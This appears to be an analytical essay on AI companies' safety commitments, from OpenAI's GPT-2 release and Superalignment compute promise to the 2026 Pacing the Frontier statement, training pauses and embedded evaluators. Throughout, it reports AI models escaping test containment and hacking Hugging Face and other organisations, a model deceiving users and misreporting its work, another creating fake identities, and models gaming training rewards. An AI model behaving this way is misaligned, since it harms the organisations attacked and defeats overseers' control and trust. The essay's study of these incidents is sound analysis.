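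Publicity can explain the announcement, but it does not explain well why nine months of work followed. That work also affected OpenAI's decision to release the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing on a scale up to 10. The version with 774 million parameters scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason for the release.

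Others suspected that OpenAI was turning into an ordinary business. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. A company with a product to sell has good reason to stop giving its research away. But OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, which counts against this explanation for that model. The commercial explanation is much stronger for GPT-3, because OpenAI sold access to it from 2020 and did not release the model. Since withholding a model was now profitable, it was no longer good evidence that the company was following its charter.

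By November 2019 other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, so holding back the full version no longer protected anyone. OpenAI still kept to its timetable to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Some other developers were also cautious. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in steps, and a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 decided not to publish his copy after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish its replica, partly to show that replication was possible.

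OpenAI has since changed its account of why it was cautious about releasing GPT-2. In March 2025 it attributed its caution to a belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, which made it seem wise to treat weak systems with exaggerated care. Miles Brundage, who helped decide on the release and later left the company, replied that "none of it" rested on that belief. The original announcement supports him, because the dangers it lists are ordinary kinds of misuse. He also said that the release was fully consistent with OpenAI's later practice of releasing models gradually and learning from each step. That is only partly right, because in February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did not announce a staged release until May.

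In his 2026 principles, Altman calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to gradual release. Brundage complained that OpenAI's 2025 account made caution look foolish and shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to delay a model. Both accounts suit a company that releases models often, so the 2019 documents are better evidence of what its staff believed at the time.

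### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a team to work out within four years how to make AI that is much smarter than people do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the effort.

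One of Kahn's (2024) sources for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table shows three ways to interpret the figure that this person described. It assumes that the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the exact split in the last row is invented.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
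|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% in each of four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Very little until the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

OpenAI was also unclear about who would receive the computing power. In one place it promised the power to the new effort, and in another to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so work by other teams might count towards the promise.

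The words "to date" also fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, 20% of the July 2023 level would be only 2% of the new total. The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute, a much more generous promise than OpenAI had made.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

The team lasted ten months. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

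The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the dispute over Altman cannot have caused it, and OpenAI had failed to keep its promise even while Sutskever, one of its founders, was leading the team.

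OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned two days later. On May 17 he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. At least six other safety researchers had left the company in the preceding months. That August one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of superintelligence had left.

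Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theories about future ones. Kahn reports no answer from them about the 20%, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and most of what they said is impossible to check, although Leike made the same complaint under his own name. The sources had reason not to speak openly, because people who left OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. While the agreements were in force, former employees' silence did not show that they were satisfied.

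OpenAI's promise of computing power is the clearest case of decoupling among companies' promises about AI safety. The company publicly announced a large commitment, but its managers kept allocating chips each quarter much as they would have without it. The promise was also part of a recruitment notice, which gave OpenAI a reason to sound generous.

The team still did real research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Some of its members came from OpenAI's existing alignment team and might have done similar research anyway, but the announcement probably attracted others. Kahn's sources could also measure the company against the 20% figure, and without it their story would have been an ordinary budget dispute.

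OpenAI technically has until July 2027 to keep the promise. Under the last reading in the table, small allocations in the first year do not break it, and OpenAI has grown so much that its other safety research may already have used more than a fifth of the computing power it owned in 2023. In August 2026 the company said it was increasing the computing power devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act. It also said that month that it was moving safety and alignment work into its new secure computing environments before other work. Neither statement includes a figure, so outsiders cannot calculate whether OpenAI has reached a fifth.

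### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

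Unlike signing a statement, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI commercially. The company's annual developer conference was the next day, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model the same day OpenAI cancelled its own. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected some people to dismiss the decision as a way to excite investors. That explanation is weak because, as he pointed out, users were threatening to switch to Anthropic and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

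OpenAI gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it might have. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before. OpenAI therefore still had new products to sell, and it planned to train GPT-6.1's underlying model further for use in later versions.

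It is unclear which written standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern dangerous abilities, but the model failed on honesty and obedience. The framework also leaves the final decision to the company's leaders, as OpenAI explained in 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The framework is therefore unlikely to have decided the matter by itself.

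OpenAI did have a stricter internal standard by then. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks and says it used that time to strengthen its "alignment training and thresholds". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company's alignment requirements have become stricter since the incident and that the new requirements slow its releases. It gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI held back to meet its standards.

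If those thresholds covered releases as well as training, they existed about a month before the model failed. In that case the written standard probably influenced the decision, by turning the alarm in July into a test that the model had to pass in September. But the incident had led to the standard, and managers who were already alarmed might have shelved the model even without a written standard.

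OpenAI had other reasons not to release a model it knew to be more deceptive than the last one. Doing so that week would have been very awkward, because Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Altman had just joined a call for slower development. The model might also have been a bad product, since customers have little use for an agent that misreports its own work.

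The law is a less likely reason. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. But those rules mainly concern catastrophic risks, and there is no sign that releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have broken them.

OpenAI also kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. On the day OpenAI shelved the newer model, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson describes the model creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Apparently, either the model had passed OpenAI's own tests or the company found it much easier to cancel a launch than to withdraw a product.

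The evidence best fits an explanation in which an incident led OpenAI to raise its standard and outside pressure made the standard easy to apply. A dated document could show how much the standard contributed. If the pass mark for deception was in writing before the results came in, it remains possible, though unproven, that the standard decided the matter. If managers set the mark afterwards, they only used the standard to justify their decision.

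The press reports did not name the two evaluations or give the scores. Until OpenAI publishes the names and scores, outsiders cannot tell whether a later version built on the same model has met the standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra or only a lower one.

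## The 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement and the training pauses

By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it and Anthropic had each stopped some training over safety concerns. OpenAI had never done so before, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In late July, before either company published an account of its pauses, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so some people in the industry saw the pauses as a success for the signatories.

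### The order of events

In the same weeks, during a July test, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Neither company had given the exact date of the attack by July 24, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The table combines the companies' own posts with a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

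| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic publishes research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its own models were responsible |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports that its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests |
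| August 7 | OpenAI pauses some work on an unreleased model, Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| August 31 | Anthropic discloses pauses of its own |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis support him |
| November 30 | Amodei announces that Anthropic has postponed its next large training run |

### A request to the US government

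*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that the US government support an international effort to create the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down, or ask the government to slow anyone down yet.

The signatories' argument starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, AI's abilities might grow faster than people can learn to understand or control them, and governments and companies might want more time. But competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has a way to slow all of them together, so the signatories wanted one developed before it was needed.

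The Pacing the Frontier statement was much easier to sign than the 2023 pause letter. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign it whether or not they thought it was time to slow down, and without endorsing a particular view of the dangers.

The request was addressed to the government, so no company could grant or refuse it. A lab that stopped training in August did something the signatories had not asked for. The government's response has been mixed. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That same month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Amodei also cites a White House accord on superintelligence that favours putting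 outside evaluators in AI companies. Neither measure is a tool for slowing AI down, though a hotline might help governments agree on a way to do so. AI models had broken into several organisations that summer, which gave the government reasons for both measures that did not depend on the statement.

### Who signed, and why

The statement's website showed 1,171 signatories at one point in July, and the number soon passed 1,200. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures as of July 28 with each company's staff count on LinkedIn.

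| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

LinkedIn gives only rough employee counts, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Senior people signed more readily than others. Senior signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was missing.

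The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the signatures would show everyone how many others thought coordination might be needed. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned about a race without assurances of safety or public benefit.

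OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. The signatories were therefore in a different position from the Google employees who had to force their managers out of a contract in 2018. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement. OpenAI was more guarded and wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". It had been just as vague about limits on training in early 2023.

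### When the pauses began

The claim that the statement caused the pauses appears in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan's example is a post by Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee who had signed the statement. Roon asked whether the announcements were a "Pacing the frontier success story" and hoped that next time the labs would act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". As a signatory, Roon had some reason to want the statement to succeed. The hope for proactive action also weakens the suggestion that the statement caused the pauses, because it treats them as a reaction to the incidents.

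The announcements came three and five weeks after the statement, which fits the claim. But the companies had stopped the work before they announced it, and in most cases they have not said exactly when. The table gives the dates as precisely as their posts allow.

| Work that stopped | When it stopped |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: running its strongest models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, so probably by July 21 |
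| OpenAI: training one of the models involved in the incident | By about July 29 |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Between mid-July and August 4 |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | August 7 |
| Anthropic: outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities | Late July or early August |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Between late July and mid-August |

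Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error and gets rewards for completing tasks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the company's first restrictions to immediately after the incident. OpenAI knew by July 21 that its models were responsible, so these restrictions almost certainly began a week or more before the statement came out. Pachocki and the other signatories must have read the text before publication, and a draft could in principle have affected a decision made that week. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, which was reason enough to disconnect them.

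Mowshowitz wrote about the statement the day after it appeared, and by then Altman had also spoken about a pause in training. Forkast reports that Altman, in a podcast, called the Hugging Face attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training on the model involved. This may have been the start of the two-week pause or a separate measure.

OpenAI gave no start date for the two-week pause, but described it in the past tense on August 18. If the pause was over by then, it began no later than August 4. The statement came out on July 28, so from these dates alone, the pause could have begun before or after it.

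The dates make one of OpenAI's explanations less convincing. The company said it slowed down partly because Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI says it reached that conclusion the night before. A two-week pause that had ended by August 18 must already have been under way by then. Early test results could have worried the company a few days sooner, but the conclusion about Astra better explains what happened afterwards, including OpenAI's decision to keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

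Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says its riskier reinforcement learning stopped for "several weeks" and had mostly resumed by August 31. Amodei had probably signed the statement before this pause began, so the claim of influence passes the hoop test. That alone is weak support, because Anthropic had interrupted training for safety reasons before the statement came out. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to get rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks models could cheat on.

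Anthropic's baseline therefore already included stopping work that seemed unsafe. For OpenAI, the pause was a bigger change.

### What the companies fixed

The signatories were worried about AI taking over AI research. If they had persuaded the companies to pause, one might expect the companies to have restricted the use of AI in research or worked on ways to slow down together. Neither company said its summer pause was for either purpose. Both stopped the kinds of work in which models had escaped control or might escape it, and then worked on containing the models.

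OpenAI separated its test environments more thoroughly from the internet and from one another. It also monitored more of its models' activity, which takes an estimated 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, on top of that power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new procedure in which staff are expected to stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempt to get out of a test before the model can carry it out. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes no reason for the pauses that refers to the statement.

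There is some evidence for each step from the incident to Anthropic's pause. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It then stopped the tests and its riskier training, and repaired the weaknesses it had found. In its August 31 post, Anthropic mentions the statement when discussing coordination between companies, which it distinguishes from a single company's decision to put safety before speed. It attributes its own recent changes to the incidents.

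OpenAI's explanations are less consistent. Forlini reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, as telling reporters the same day that "everything that we're doing" was meant to prevent another such incident. According to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, Altman instead attributed the decision to research findings that showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning models that did not behave as intended.

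The three accounts could all be partly true. Of the two remarks made to reporters, Glaese's is more believable, because an embarrassed company would rather seem to be acting on its own research than reacting to a hack. Her remark also fits what OpenAI did immediately after the incident. None of the three accounts includes the statement as a reason.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a better claim than the Pacing the Frontier statement to have influenced the August 7 pause in work on Astra. The framework defines the critical level of hacking ability roughly as being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced the pause the day after it decided that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. (Some press reports said that it had.) Without a written threshold, OpenAI's managers could more easily have waited for firmer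 results, as could Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But the worst incident in OpenAI's history had happened only weeks earlier, and its managers might have been just as careful without the framework.

The pause also covered only the work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules. Altman said he hoped the model's release would not take "too long" (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra by September.

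The statement probably influenced how the companies described their actions. OpenAI put the word "pacing" in the title of its August 18 post, and Pachocki told reporters that companies and countries needed tools for coordinating "this sort of pacing". A company can use the word without admitting that it has stopped any work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that the frontier companies had all settled on it, and calls it more anodyne than the alternatives.

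The signatures could also have made the pauses longer or easier to defend. Each company could see that people at its main rival shared its worries, so its managers had less reason to fear being the only ones to slow down. This is plausible, but confirming it would require an internal message in which someone made this argument when deciding how long to wait, and none is public.

### Investors, courts, the White House and departing staff

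In August both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This could have encouraged or discouraged a pause, because investors might welcome evidence that a company could control its models but might also worry about delays. If OpenAI had stopped training mainly to impress investors, it would have had little reason to wait until the two-week pause was over to describe it in full. This explanation fits Anthropic even less well. On August 14 it said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Some of its riskier training had probably already stopped, but it did not publicise this for another two weeks. The share offerings may have affected how and when the companies announced their pauses more than the pauses themselves.

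Another possible commercial benefit of pacing is that rules that slowed everyone would protect companies that were already ahead. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a TechCrunch report, Ball had said that Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download, could undermine the leading labs' business. That benefit to the leaders is a reason to be suspicious of the statement's request to the government, but it does not explain why a company would stop its own training while its rivals carried on.

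The influence of legal risk is harder to judge. A company whose models break into other organisations' computers risks lawsuits, and one that continued the same tests unchanged would have struggled to argue after a second incident that it had taken reasonable care. Lawyers at both companies may well have advised stopping. If so, the incidents were still the underlying cause, because they created the legal risk. The Florida attorney general's case and the Senate hearing on rogue agents became pressing only in September, too late to have started the pauses.

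The White House had a voluntary review of new AI models, whose details were not public in August. The review could have given OpenAI a reason to delay Astra's release until government testers had seen the model, but it is a weaker explanation for stopping reinforcement learning on models that were still far from release.

Staff pressure is a more plausible explanation, at least for OpenAI. Four people in senior safety or ethics roles had recently left the company, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Joshua Achiam, another of the four who left, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Alarm among staff could therefore have led to both the statement and the companies' caution.

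Nolan writes that the incidents also prompted the statement. They must have encouraged some people to sign, but the statement does not mention them. The organisers had probably started before OpenAI's disclosure, since it is unlikely that employees of several competing companies agreed on a text and collected more than a thousand signatures in the week after it. In its endorsement, Anthropic connected the statement to its own June research on recursive self-improvement, which fits an earlier start.

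Comparing companies gives limited evidence about whether the statement influenced the pauses. Anthropic was only the second leading lab to disclose pauses. By then, Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the statement and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own on August 5, but the company had not announced a similar pause. Neither signatures nor an incident was enough by itself to lead to an announced pause. Google did not disclose until September 18 that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, so a lab's silence in August is poor evidence about what it was doing.

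Most likely, the incidents caused the first pauses and concern about Astra extended OpenAI's. Without *Pacing the Frontier*, the two companies would probably have stopped much the same work at about the same time.

### Why Amodei accepted a slowdown

On September 12 Amodei went further than the signatories of the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had rejected a slowdown in 2023 and still thought one would have made little sense then, so he explained what had changed.

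Amodei argued that in 2023 nobody could have said what to do with the extra time from a slowdown. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or hacking, so trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn a great deal from them about how to build AI well. Amodei thought that if a slowdown gave researchers another year or two before models became critically powerful, they could use it to greatly reduce the danger.

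He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of agents had pursued a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

This explanation is coherent, but it misses part of what the 2023 signatories wanted. They had proposed using the six months to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit, as well as to study the models. Labs did not need a dangerous model to start writing those rules. Amodei's essay calls for common safety standards and outside evaluators, which would have been useful to have in place by 2026.

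Amodei's commercial position had also changed. In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and a pause would have delayed its attempt to catch up. By September 2026 it was one of the two leaders. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Self-interest could explain both of Amodei's positions, but so could the facts he cites, because the models and the incidents had changed too.

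Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic four days before the essay probably did not cause it. Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response, and Anthropic had already said on August 31, more than a week before Coxon resigned, that it would soon explain how it meant to contribute to coordinated pacing. The public alarm after the resignation may have affected the essay's date or tone.

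Altman agreed with Amodei the same day, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported Amodei. Much of this support reflected existing opinions. Altman had already told Axios on September 3 that OpenAI would from then on "be paced by" its progress on alignment and safety (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks.

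Musk's support was narrower than it sounded. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. Anthropic was also a major customer of his data centres. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan. The plan also called for coordination, first among companies in democracies and then between governments, including China's.

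### Outside evaluators inside the companies

One part of the plan did change what OpenAI promised. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and within hours Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

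This is much better evidence of a text's influence than the training pauses are. Amodei named a specific measure, and OpenAI, a competitor with no known plan to announce it that day, adopted it almost immediately in nearly the same terms. Neither the July incident nor OpenAI's share offering explains why Altman made this particular promise on September 12. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the Hugging Face attack, so it might eventually have agreed to permanent evaluators without Amodei's essay, though probably later.

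Anthropic's commitment may have influenced OpenAI more than Amodei's argument did. Once Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI would have looked careless if it had refused, however persuasive the essay was. This is how Amodei's "race to the top" is supposed to work. For Anthropic, the essay recorded a decision that Amodei had the power to make.

Anthropic has begun to act on its promise to admit evaluators. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company agreed in October to an independent evaluation by METR, which published results in November. METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei wrote at the end of November that the company had started working with embedded evaluators. A single review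 is less than the permanent presence Amodei described in September, so the important test is whether evaluators stay and can report things that Anthropic would rather keep private.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's evaluators have started work. If they start now, the White House accord could be a reason as well as Altman's promise, because it has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes an agreement with Trump in which several leading companies committed to police their own models.

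The summer pauses show why evaluators would matter. An evaluator at OpenAI in July could have recorded the day each kind of work stopped, so outsiders would not have to infer it from the tense of a verb in a blog post. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case when to slow down.

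### Anthropic's postponed training run and 14-day rule

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of making a model, before reinforcement learning. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Unlike the summer pauses, the delay did not follow an incident at the company. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

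Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company planned to use the time for safety and security. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work and setting up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new advanced models, although it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

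A six-week pause is a substantial sacrifice if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about half its lead.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. Unlike the summer pauses, this rule addresses the danger that *Pacing the Frontier* described, because it slows the use of each model to help build the next. The statement might therefore have influenced the rule. But by November Amodei had other reasons to act, including METR's findings and Anthropic's declaration that it had reached its threshold for automated research.

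Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry, according to UNN. If a company finished a new model every 90 days and could not begin the next until it could use the last one, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait would double it. In practice, either wait would slow researchers less than this because they can keep working with older models. Anthropic says it may lengthen its wait over time.

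Amodei presented these measures as a demonstration that Anthropic believed in the laws he was proposing, which would include risk assessments, compulsory testing and limits on the speed of self-improvement. That suggests his September essay had some effect on his company, since a chief executive who has told the world to slow down would find it awkward to start his next large training run on schedule. But the worries that led him to write the essay could also have led him to postpone the run, and no outsider can separate their influence from the essay's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times circumstances compel it to act in ways that are not obvious.

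The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, after falling below their offering price of $83 the week before. One day's trading also reflects other news, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

Critics object that outsiders cannot verify the postponement or the 14-day rule. Large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or unfinished software, and only Anthropic knows when it meant to begin. The critics also point out that Anthropic's October filing for the share offering had already disclosed a delay. If it was the same delay, investors had known for weeks about a step that Amodei presented as new. That would make the announcement less impressive but the delay more credible, since a company can be sued for misleading investors in a filing.

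Embedded evaluators could check both measures by looking in Anthropic's records for when the company had planned to start the run and whether its researchers used a new model during its first two weeks. They will first be able to report on the postponement in January, when Anthropic has to start the run or extend the delay.
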